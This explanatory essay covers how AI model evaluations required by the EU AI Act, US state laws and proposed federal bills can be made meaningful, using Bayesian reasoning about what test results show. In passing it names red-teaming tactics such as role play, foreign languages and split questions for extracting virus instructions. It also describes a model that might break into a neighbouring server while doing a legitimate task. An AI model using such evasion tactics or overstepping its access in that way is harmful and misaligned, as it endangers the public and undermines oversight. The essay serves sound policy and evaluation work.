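# What makes a legally required AI model evaluation meaningful

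## What a model evaluation is and which laws require one

A model evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate their models before release and publish some of the results in a report usually called a system card. For years they did this largely by choice. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they handle the most serious risks, and New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. A mandated evaluation is one that such a law requires, or one that a developer runs to follow a code of practice it uses to show compliance with the law.

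*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from risk assessment. In the paper's terms, a risk assessment sets out which harms could occur, how likely and severe they are, and how much of them an organisation will accept. An evaluation tests empirically whether a failure happens, how often and under which conditions. A developer can therefore write a long risk assessment based on very little testing.

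### Five kinds of test

The cheapest kind of evaluation to run is a question set, a fixed list of questions with known answers. One well-known example, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), is a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In one common scoring method, software reads the probability that the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D and compares the most likely letter with the answer key, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. This makes the test fast and easy to repeat. However, El Filali and Bedar consider MMLU effectively solved by the newest models, so it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one.

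In a task-based test, the model does a job, often using tools. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model has to fix the bug by changing the program, and the scorer then runs the program to check the fix. Such tests are closer to real work, but more can go wrong with them. If the instructions omit a file path that the grading software expects, the model may fail only because it guessed the wrong path.

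In red-teaming, experts act as hostile users and try to make the model behave in ways the developer meant to prevent. A virologist might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for growing a dangerous virus, using role play, foreign languages and questions split into harmless-looking parts. The result is mainly a record of which attacks worked.

A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers give two groups the same task and let only one group use the model. Suppose 100 novices plan a laboratory procedure with the model and 100 others plan it with a search engine. If 30 in the first group and 20 in the second produce a workable plan, the uplift is ten percentage points. These studies are slow and expensive because they need participants and expert graders, but they are the most direct measure of what a would-be attacker gains from the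 model.

Finally, a safeguard test assumes the model has a dangerous ability and checks the barriers meant to block its use, such as the model's training to refuse or a filter that screens its output. A tester might send 1,000 requests for malicious software, some plain and some disguised, to the version that the public will use, and count how many get past the barriers. Red-teamers often do this work too, but a safeguard test, unlike red-teaming, must define which barrier is being tested and what counts as a failure.

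The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, lists most of these methods. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it also includes several others, such as simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a dangerous trait so that they can study it.

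### Capability, propensity and affordance

The legal texts repeatedly refer to a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability is something the model can do under suitable conditions, such as finding a flaw in a program. A propensity is something it tends to do without being specifically asked. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. An affordance is what the model's surroundings allow it to do, which depends on whether it has internet access, passwords or a budget, and on how closely people oversee it, which is CSET's example.

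A tester can reach different conclusions about how dangerous a model is depending on whether they examine its capabilities, affordances or propensities. For example, a model that can write working attack code, used in a chat window without internet access, can give the code to a user, who must do the rest. With a command line and a company's login details, the same model could run the code itself. The added access changes the model's affordances but not its capability. Whether it would run the code without being asked is a matter of propensity, which a coding test doesn't measure.

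So a capability test by itself covers only part of the risk. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, says it is hard to say whether a given set of evaluations is sufficient, partly because of the model's power, how it is used and who has access to it.

### What the laws demand

A law can require a developer to test its model, publish what it tested, or submit to an audit. It can also authorize the government to run its own tests. Existing laws combine these provisions in different ways.

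Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm in the Union arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to CSET, the duties currently apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

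The legal requirement depends mostly on that phrase, which has little fixed meaning. El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act gives hardly any guidance on what such an evaluation should include, which leaves developers to define it while experts still disagree about the methods. They also see a reason for this, since testing techniques change so fast that a statute that named specific tests would soon be out of date.

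The Code of Practice is meant to fill the gap. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer may decline to sign, as Meta did, but must then show compliance another way. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, which include demanding access to a model, took effect a year later.

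California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. "Frontier" models are those at the leading edge of capability, which the statute defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Developers of such models have heavier duties if their annual revenue is above $500 million. They can choose their own tests, but they must describe in the framework how they assess catastrophic risk, follow the framework, and publish a summary of the assessments when they release a new frontier model.

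New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended before its start date, is similar to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by the think tank AEI, describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law | Main demand | Who falls under it | Date |
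|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test the model; also mitigate risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, at present above 10^25 training operations | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report critical incidents | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with the heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 |
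| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Large developers of frontier models, on lines close to California's | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Submit to an annual independent compliance audit, besides framework and incident duties | Large developers of frontier models | Audits from 2028 |

Tam calls the Illinois audits "compliance audits", meaning that they check whether a developer follows its own framework rather than test the model. If the framework promises only a weak test and the developer runs it, the auditor will find nothing wrong. This explains how NPR could report in autumn 2026, after Illinois had acted, that no law yet mandates third-party evaluation of the models themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that legislators should introduce such a mandate and specify how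 extensive the evaluations must be.

### US federal policy in December 2026

No US federal statute required a model evaluation in early December 2026. The federal government had a voluntary testing scheme for companies, a set of pledges, and several competing bills.

The testing scheme comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for an access period of up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides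 which models count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that this puts an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator in charge of the threshold.

The order expressly rules out "mandatory governmental licensing" (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that the scheme is not voluntary in practice because no leading company can realistically stay out. He cites Jessica Tillipman's observation that firms will have to take part if they want federal business. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects to the secrecy because most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the order covers the model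 they are training. Ball also doubts that intelligence agencies can do much in 30 days to make a model safer.

The administration finalised its framework for testing AI models by the start of August, but it was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a company has to release results, or even disclose that a review took place. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model. The NSA may well learn about a model's hacking ability from a test under the order, but a state regulator has no right to the result, and the benchmark does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

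On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. No statute requires them to meet either deadline.

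A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

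The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, the matters that California, New York and Illinois regulate. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would leave stronger state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). As of 1 December, Obernolte had not endorsed the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

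Two rival bills have since appeared, and both would prescribe more than the FRONTIER Act does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to have a licence to release a model and, like the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to verify models. The draft SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the developer uses them internally or releases them, but most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it under Democratic majorities in both chambers and a Republican president. The scope and timing of any resulting law seem uncertain,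 as Crowell & Moring say.

### A cyberattack law and a quiz

A developer can meet a legal duty to evaluate its model without doing much to serve the law's purpose. Suppose a legislature wants to prevent large-scale cyberattacks, so it requires every developer of a frontier model to "evaluate the model for cyber risk" before release and publish the result. One developer gives its model 500 multiple-choice questions on computer security, such as which protocol encrypts web traffic, what a buffer overflow is, and which of four lines of code lets an intruder into a database. The model answers 420 correctly, and the developer publishes a score of 84 per cent. On a literal reading, the developer has complied with the law, because it tested the model on cybersecurity and published the result.

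In its one-page summary of the June order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that can find previously unknown vulnerabilities on their own, write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and carry out complex operations with little human help. The quiz does not test any of these dangerous abilities. A model could know what a buffer overflow is but fail to find one in a million lines of real code, while a model with a middling score might find one easily, given a command line and a few hours. The 84 per cent is shaky even as a measure of knowledge, because El Filali and Bedar warn that scoring by answer letter can favour models that suit the format.

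The developer also ran the quiz without tools, so the score does not show what the model could do with the affordances customers will give it. No question gave the model an opportunity to break into a system uninvited, so its propensity to do so is unknown. The quiz included no requests that a safeguard should block, and no human attacker took part, so the regulator cannot tell whether the model's refusals hold up or how much a criminal would gain from using it. Neither the law nor the developer set a score that would delay release, so 84 per cent does not count for or against releasing the model.

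## What a law needs to learn from an evaluation

The developer in the cyberattack example picked a test before anyone had worked out what the regulator needed to know. European law at least provides an objective to start from. According to CSET's summary, Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluations "in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks". Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also agree to interpret every commitment in light of that objective, so a signatory that offered the security quiz as its cyber evaluation would have trouble defending it by appealing to a commitment's literal wording. That objective doesn't specify a test, but a legislature, or an official who applies its law, can use five steps to get from an objective to a test.

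### From objective to test

1. Name the interest that the law protects.
2. Write a risk scenario, a step-by-step account of how a model could contribute to harming that interest.
3. Find the point in the scenario at which the model makes a difference.
4. Choose a quantity to measure at that point.
5. Say which decision the result could change.

The Code already covers part of this by requiring signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk that, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), anticipate how the risk could arise in the real world. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), a *Science* article whose authors include staff of the EU's AI Office, gives the reason for looking at a particular point in the scenario. A model's outputs can have many effects, only some of them harmful, so an evaluation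 has to consider the path from the model to the harm.

The cyberattack law might protect the operation of essential services such as hospitals. In one scenario, a moderately skilled criminal gang targets a chain of hospitals. It picks an open-source program that the hospitals' record systems rely on, finds an unreported flaw, writes an exploit, breaks in, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom.

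Suppose that such gangs can already choose targets, buy encryption software and collect ransoms, but lack people who can find a new flaw and exploit it. A model that can do this would remove their main obstacle, so the evaluation should test that ability. It could measure the share of real flaws that the model finds and exploits with the tools and computing budget a gang could afford. All the flaws would have been discovered too recently to appear in the training data. Say the test uses 50 flaws. If the model exploits none of them, the developer releases it as planned. If it exploits 20, the developer first offers it only to security firms, which can repair widely used programs before criminals get the same help. Choosing the exact threshold is a separate problem, but developers can draw on published examples for the general form. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published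 template wording under which a model that can carry out sufficiently sophisticated cyberattacks on its own is an unacceptable risk unless it has adequate safeguards.

The quiz fails at step 3 because the gang can already look up the answers to textbook questions, such as what a buffer overflow is. It seems connected to the protected interest and the scenario because it is about cybersecurity. Adding a decision would not fix this. If the developer had promised to delay release at a score of 90 per cent, the delay would depend on a score that has little to do with the gang's chances of success.

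Mougan and colleagues consider nearly the same scenario, in which an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source code. They compare three existing test suites, HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym, which all have the model attempt this in a controlled environment. They acknowledge that the three suites leave out other kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption, but argue that a test can still be suitable if it is specific and realistic enough for one concrete scenario. This is reasonable, but it leaves harms nobody has imagined untested. Adding scenarios and red-teaming without a fixed script both help, though neither closes the gap completely.

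### Four questions that need different evidence

A regulator that asks for a model to be evaluated for cyber risk may want to know whether the model can contribute to cyber harm, whether its safeguards work, whether it behaves as intended, or whether the developer did what it promised.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Example under the cyberattack law |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model contribute to the harm? | Tasks from the risk scenario, run with good tools and without refusals in the way; uplift studies | The model exploits 20 of 50 recent flaws |
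| Do its safeguards hold? | Determined attacks on the version that the public will use | 3 of 1,000 disguised requests produce a working exploit |
| Does it behave as intended? | Observation of ordinary work in which the model could misbehave and nobody has told it to | Asked to repair one server, the model never logs in to another |
| Did the developer do what it promised? | Records, test logs, interviews with staff | The developer ran each test that its framework lists |

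A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. If a tester asks the public version of a model for exploits and gets none, the model may be unable to write them or may just have refused. The difference matters if someone steals the model and trains the refusals away. A model with excellent safeguards against criminal users might still break into a neighbouring server while doing a legitimate job, because nobody made a request that the safeguards could block.

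Checking promises appeals to regulators because it is the easiest of the four to enforce. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, separates evaluations that check a developer's claims from those that apply independent criteria. Checking claims tends to give a yes-or-no finding, and US consumer protection law already provides remedies against false ones. But a developer can pass by promising little, which is the weakness of the Illinois compliance audits. The Code tries to prevent this by making signatories review their own frameworks at least once a year after release. They must check whether they followed the framework and whether it is adequate for the risks of their models, including those they expect over the next 12 months.

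Article 92(1) of the AI Act gives the Commission separate powers for the two purposes. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model under point (a) to check that the developer complies with the Act, if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. Under point (b), it may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. An official could find under point (a) that a developer ran every required test, and under point (b) that its model is still seriously dangerous.

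A compliance check may also require someone to test the model, because developers' obligations include assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The European Commission must still decide the purpose of an evaluation before it requests access, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires that access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

### Would any result change a decision?

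The last of the five steps, naming a decision, is the one most open to dispute. The argument for it runs as follows.

1. A mandated evaluation costs the developer and the regulator time and money, so the legislature needs a benefit to set against the cost.
2. The benefit has to be a reduction in the harm that the legislature wants to prevent.
3. A test result reduces harm only if somebody acts differently because of it, for example by delaying a release or adding a safeguard.
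4. If every possible result would lead everyone to act in the same way, nobody acts differently because of the result.
5. An evaluation of that kind therefore has no benefit to set against its cost, and the legislature should not require it.

A test that a model passes can be worth running even if the release date stays the same, as long as a failure would have moved the date. The decision can also be a small one, such as whether to test further. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with simple tests that need few resources, because a model that clearly cannot do a simplified task is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Evaluators can then stop, and run more demanding tests only if the result is unclear or worrying.

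Evaluations can be useful for more than checking claims. NTIA also lists improving a company's internal processes and giving outsiders assurance. A published result informs the public, a series of results builds scientific knowledge, and a developer that expects a test may take more care.

Informing the public fits the argument fairly easily, because the public makes decisions too. A hospital can choose another supplier after reading a bad result, and voters can press for a stricter law. But if any possible reader counts, almost every test qualifies, including the quiz. A legislature that relies on this benefit ought to say who would read the result and what they might do with it.

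Knowledge is harder to fit into the argument. One year's score may change nothing, but a legislature could conclude from five years of comparable scores that attack skills are growing faster than defences. The argument then applies to the series rather than the single test, and it supports requiring the same measurement every year. Some research also proves useful in ways nobody foresaw, and premise 3 does not count that usefulness in advance. This is a real exception, but it seems a better reason to fund research than to compel a developer to do it.

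Deterrence is a counterexample to premise 3 as it stands, because a developer may repair a fault before the test has produced any result. However, deterrence still depends on what a result could lead to, just as drivers slow down for a speed camera because a photograph can lead to a fine. If no result could lead to a lost sale, a delayed release or a penalty, the developer has little to fear from the test. The process would still have a benefit, because a company that has to run evaluations must hire people who can run them and must keep records. But a relevant test would bring much of the same benefit, so this does little to justify an irrelevant one.

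The argument still holds if "somebody" includes the public, and if results include series of results and results that a developer expects. In practice, a legislature that follows it has to name a person, a decision and a result that would change that decision.

### Which errors count

Even a regulator who knows the protected interest and the decision can have trouble choosing what to measure. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include those used in medical devices and law enforcement, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examine this requirement using the example of software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They begin with an app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate, but note that melanoma is so rare that a system that always answers "no melanoma" could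 score about as well.

For example, suppose 200 of 100,000 people have melanoma. System A flags no one. System B finds 180 of the 200 cases but also wrongly flags 4,990 people, or 5 per cent of those without melanoma.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are correct | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Recall: share of melanomas found | 0% | 90% |
| Precision: share of alarms that are correct | No alarms | 3.5% |

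The useless system has the higher accuracy because accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary visit to a dermatologist. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that a developer can instead multiply one kind of error by a factor U to express how much worse it is. If a missed melanoma is U times as bad as a false alarm, the errors of System A add up to 200U and those of System B to 20U + 4,990. System B is better when U is above about 28. Further testing cannot show whether a missed melanoma is 10 or 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and some ethicists deny that one can weigh a death against the efficiency of a health service at all.

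"Protect health" therefore doesn't determine which system is accurate enough, and neither does the Act. Under the Act, "accuracy" broadly means how well a system does its intended job, and providers choose their own measures and justify them in the technical documentation. Technical standards are in preparation, but the paper predicts that they will focus on procedure, because European standards bodies usually avoid hard value questions. It recommends documenting the value judgement behind the choice of measures and reporting each measure separately, because a combined score hides which error a system makes.

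That seems the least a regulator should ask for. But it only makes the choice visible, and a provider can thoroughly document a bad choice. The cyberattack test also has this problem. Unless the tester gives more weight to flaws that could do more damage, a model that exploits 20 flaws in obscure programs scores higher than one that exploits a single flaw in software that every hospital runs.

### Testing the whole system in use

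An agency can satisfy a legal duty to report how its software performs with measures that leave out errors. The US government's Automated Targeting System picks out travellers and cargo at the border as possible threats, and a federal rule on technology spending requires the Department of Homeland Security to report how it performs. The department reported on uptime, the number of shipments examined, the value of drugs seized, the travellers denied boarding and the savings from retiring old equipment. The system beat its target on every measure, but none covered accuracy or false alarms.

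In *The Law of Evaluation*, the Stanford researchers Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) use this example in a broader argument about AI governance. They contend that the United States already has much of the law it needs for serious evaluation. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires federal agencies to set goals and measure results, and the Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of their important programmes. Procurement rules let agencies demand prototypes and pilots before they buy a product, and monitor its quality afterwards.

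They also want agencies to test the whole system in use, including the staff who work with it. A benchmark can show that a model diagnoses accurately, but not that a hospital using it misdiagnoses fewer patients. Finding that out requires comparing similar cases with and without the tool, ideally in a randomised trial. Colorado's labour department ran such a trial of an AI assistant for staff who decide benefit claims. The staff liked it, and the results looked better than past figures, but the assistant saved no time compared with a control group, so relying on user feedback would have led the department to the wrong conclusion about speed. The assistant may have made different reviewers' decisions more consistent.

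The obvious objection to these laws is their poor record. Agencies learned to set goals they could easily meet, and evaluation offices are tiny. The Treasury has fewer than five full-time evaluation staff among more than 100,000 employees. Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications affecting people's rights in 2024, but its evaluation plan for 2025 mentions none of them. Ho and colleagues concede the danger of "compliance theater" but see the laws as a framework to build on. They think the outcome depends on whether agencies specify results and how serious errors would be, give independent evaluators access, and attach consequences to failure. They answer the complaint that evaluation slows innovation by arguing that it makes vendors compete on demonstrated performance. They accept that AI agents are harder to evaluate because they act with more autonomy, and see this as a reason for continuous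 monitoring.

Their case is persuasive for software that an agency buys and uses, but it applies less well to the catastrophic risks covered by the AI Act and the state laws. The US statutes mainly bind federal agencies, so they give a regulator little power over a company that releases a model to the public. Nobody can run a randomised trial of biological attacks, either. For such harms, a regulator has to reason from a scenario and test the parts that can be tested safely.

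### A risk outside the definition

A legislature with a clear objective and a plausible scenario can still fail to require a test because its definitions exclude the model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that this has happened with ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the larger ones through a filtered online service.

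The AI Act's objective seems to cover such a model. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it, and turning it into a weapon.

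The duties in Article 55, however, apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It does not specify whether many tasks within biology would count. Recital 98 suggests ESM3 might qualify, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters and broad self-supervised training as general, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. But the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, as an indicator of generality, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically to model physical systems.

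The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk even if its training compute falls below the threshold, and the Act's criteria for doing so mention biological sequences. But if ESM3 isn't general-purpose, the Commission can't designate it, and the AI Office can't use Article 92(1)(b) to find out how dangerous it is, because that provision covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk.

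The paper makes a stronger case for the gap in the law than for the size of the danger. Its ratings of the seven steps are subjective judgements based on ESM3's documentation, and no one has checked them by experiment. The paper also acknowledges that its chain simplifies practical obstacles, such as getting materials and laboratory access and avoiding detection. It cites other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. An evaluation could help settle the disagreement, but under the present guidelines Article 55 does not require the developer to run one.

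Qureshi and colleagues discuss four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, or it could revise its guidelines, which are not binding and can be changed by the Commission alone. The legislature could amend the Act so that a model doesn't have to be general-purpose to count as a systemic risk, which would be more robust but slow. The EU could also use other laws, such as export controls or its planned biotechnology legislation. Qureshi and colleagues prefer designation together with new guidelines.

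Under any of these remedies, the regulator would still have to specify which decision the evaluation should inform. Restricting access, the usual safeguard, can't recall copies of the small ESM3 model that people have already downloaded. A test of ESM3 could still affect whether the developer publishes the larger versions or its next model, so a duty to evaluate would be most useful before those releases.

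## How much a test result should change the estimate of risk

Once a regulator has chosen a scenario, a measurement and a decision, and a developer has submitted its result, the regulator still has to decide how much to change its estimate of the risk. An evaluation's informational value is how much the regulator can learn about that risk from the result. It depends on the test's alarm rates, which are how often it flags dangerous models and how often it flags safe ones. An alarm can be any result that counts as a warning, such as a model exploiting 20 of 50 software flaws.

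Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the alarm rates with the regulator's starting estimate:

odds after the result = odds before the result × (share of dangerous models that give this result ÷ share of safe models that give this result)

A test result should change the estimate of risk only to the extent that it is more common among dangerous models than safe ones, or the reverse. The odds of danger are the number of dangerous models for each safe one, so they are 1 to 9 if 10 per cent of models are dangerous. These odds rise sixfold if dangerous models produce the result six times as often as safe ones, and stay the same if both produce it equally often.

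### Three invented tests

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 new models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The regulator accepts a release only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 5 per cent. A demanding test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 40 per cent of the safe ones. Of the 450 models it flags, 90 are dangerous, so a flag raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to 20 per cent. Of the 550 it does not flag, only 10 are dangerous, or 1.8 per cent, which is below the regulator's limit.

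| Invented test | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Estimate after no alarm | Estimate after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 90% | 40% | 1.8% | 20% |
| Lax | 30% | 5% | 7.6% | 40% |
| Saturated | 95% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

Developers would probably prefer the lax test, because 925 of the 1,000 models pass it. But 70 of them are dangerous, so a pass leaves the estimate at 7.6 per cent, above the regulator's limit. An alarm from the lax test is more worrying than one from the demanding test, because few safe models trigger the lax test.

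A test is saturated when nearly every current model gets a top score. Neither a top score, which would normally raise an alarm, nor the rare clean result should then change the estimate of risk, because dangerous and safe models are equally likely to produce either. Kaur (2026) makes the same point about red-teaming in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If attackers break through 90 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of safe ones, their failure against a new model is no evidence that it is safe, even though their overall success rate is high.

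A test that flags every model may have become too easy, or, more worryingly, all the models may be dangerous. The regulator can't tell which from the results, so it needs a harder test.

### Failing an easy task and failing a hard one

HonestCyberEval, one of the three cyber test suites that Mougan and colleagues compare, is demanding for the developer because it makes the model's task easy by providing the code segments that contain the planted flaws. If a model fails despite that help, the result is good evidence of low risk. Success is only weak evidence of high risk, because many models that would be harmless in practice can also exploit a flaw once someone has pointed it out.

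The reverse is true of a hard task with no hints. Few safe models succeed, so success is alarming, but many dangerous models fail too, so failure provides little reassurance. A developer that reports "the model could not complete the full intrusion" may therefore have passed only a lax test, which would not justify release in the invented example. Even failure at the easy task is reassuring only if the tester gave the model suitable tools and made sure it was trying. Otherwise the test may detect far fewer than 90 per cent of dangerous models.

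### What the result is worth to the regulator

Kaur shows that a regulator who wants to minimise expected losses should allow release when the odds that a model is dangerous are below 1 to L, where L is the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. A limit of 5 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, so this regulator would be treating a dangerous release as 19 times as bad as a needless delay.

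If a needless delay counts as a loss of one unit, the regulator can put a value on each test. Without a test, it holds back all 1,000 models because the 10 per cent risk is above its 5 per cent limit, and this needlessly delays 900 safe models, for a loss of 900 units. With the demanding test, it wrongly releases 10 dangerous models (190 units) and wrongly delays 360 safe ones (360 units), for a total loss of 550. The demanding test therefore reduces the loss by 350 units. The lax test does not reduce it, because neither result brings the estimated risk below 5 per cent and the regulator still holds back every model. Decision theorists call the reduction in loss from a test its value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this as the reduction in expected loss that a signal makes possible when the decision-maker uses it optimally.

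The lax test does much better if only 3 per cent of models are dangerous. The regulator would release every model by default, with an expected loss of 570 units across the 1,000 models. An alarm from the lax test would raise the estimated risk to about 16 per cent, which is enough to stop a release. Using the test reduces the expected loss by about 123 units, compared with 125 for the demanding test. So a test that can't clear a suspicious model may still be useful for catching the occasional dangerous one in a group the regulator already considers fairly safe.

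Organisations don't always act on what they learn. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) applies value-of-information reasoning to a firm's own evaluation programme. Over the five months it covers, the firm received findings every fortnight but changed its production system only three times. According to the paper, the firm may have been shorter of repair capacity than of information, but a policy of bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern.

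### Clean results and rare failures

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful answers to a set of hostile prompts. How reassuring this is depends on how rare the harmful answers would be in a bad model. Kaur compares a model that gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts with one that does so half as often. For a clean result on n independent prompts, the ratio in Bayes' rule is

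((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2))ⁿ

Each harmless answer is slightly more likely from the better model, and these small differences multiply over many prompts. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts. If the worse model fails on 1 per cent of them, a clean result is 0.07 times as likely from it as from the better model, and would lower the invented regulator's estimate from 10 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If the worse model fails on 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77, and a clean result would lower the estimate only to 7.9 per cent. At that failure rate, the regulator would need a clean result on about 1,500 prompts to get below 5 per cent. It would need about 15,000 if the worse model failed only once in 10,000.

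Adding prompts helps less than these figures suggest, because many prompts are variations on one template and a model tends to treat them alike. If prompts come in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274 independent ones. The same applies to whole tests. Three clean results on the lax test would lower the estimate to 4.3 per cent if the tests' errors were independent, but tests with similar questions will mostly miss the same dangerous models.

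A better procedure can change the estimate of risk by the same amount with far fewer prompts. Suppose a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If one campaign fails, the odds of danger fall ninefold. The same drop would take about 4,400 prompts in the 0.1 per cent case. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attackers sent a hundred messages, because each message depended on the answers before it. Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them on any real red team. The mathematics is old and simple, as the paper says, so the uncertainty lies mainly in the rates a regulator puts into it.

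### Four criteria for an informative test

Under EU law, an evaluation can be required only if it is suitable, among other conditions. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria for judging whether an evaluation is informative enough to be suitable: realism, sensitivity, specificity and rigor. They treat each as a matter of degree, to be judged case by case. Each also affects the alarm rates, although they don't put it in those terms. A test can meet three of the criteria and still mislead because it fails the fourth.

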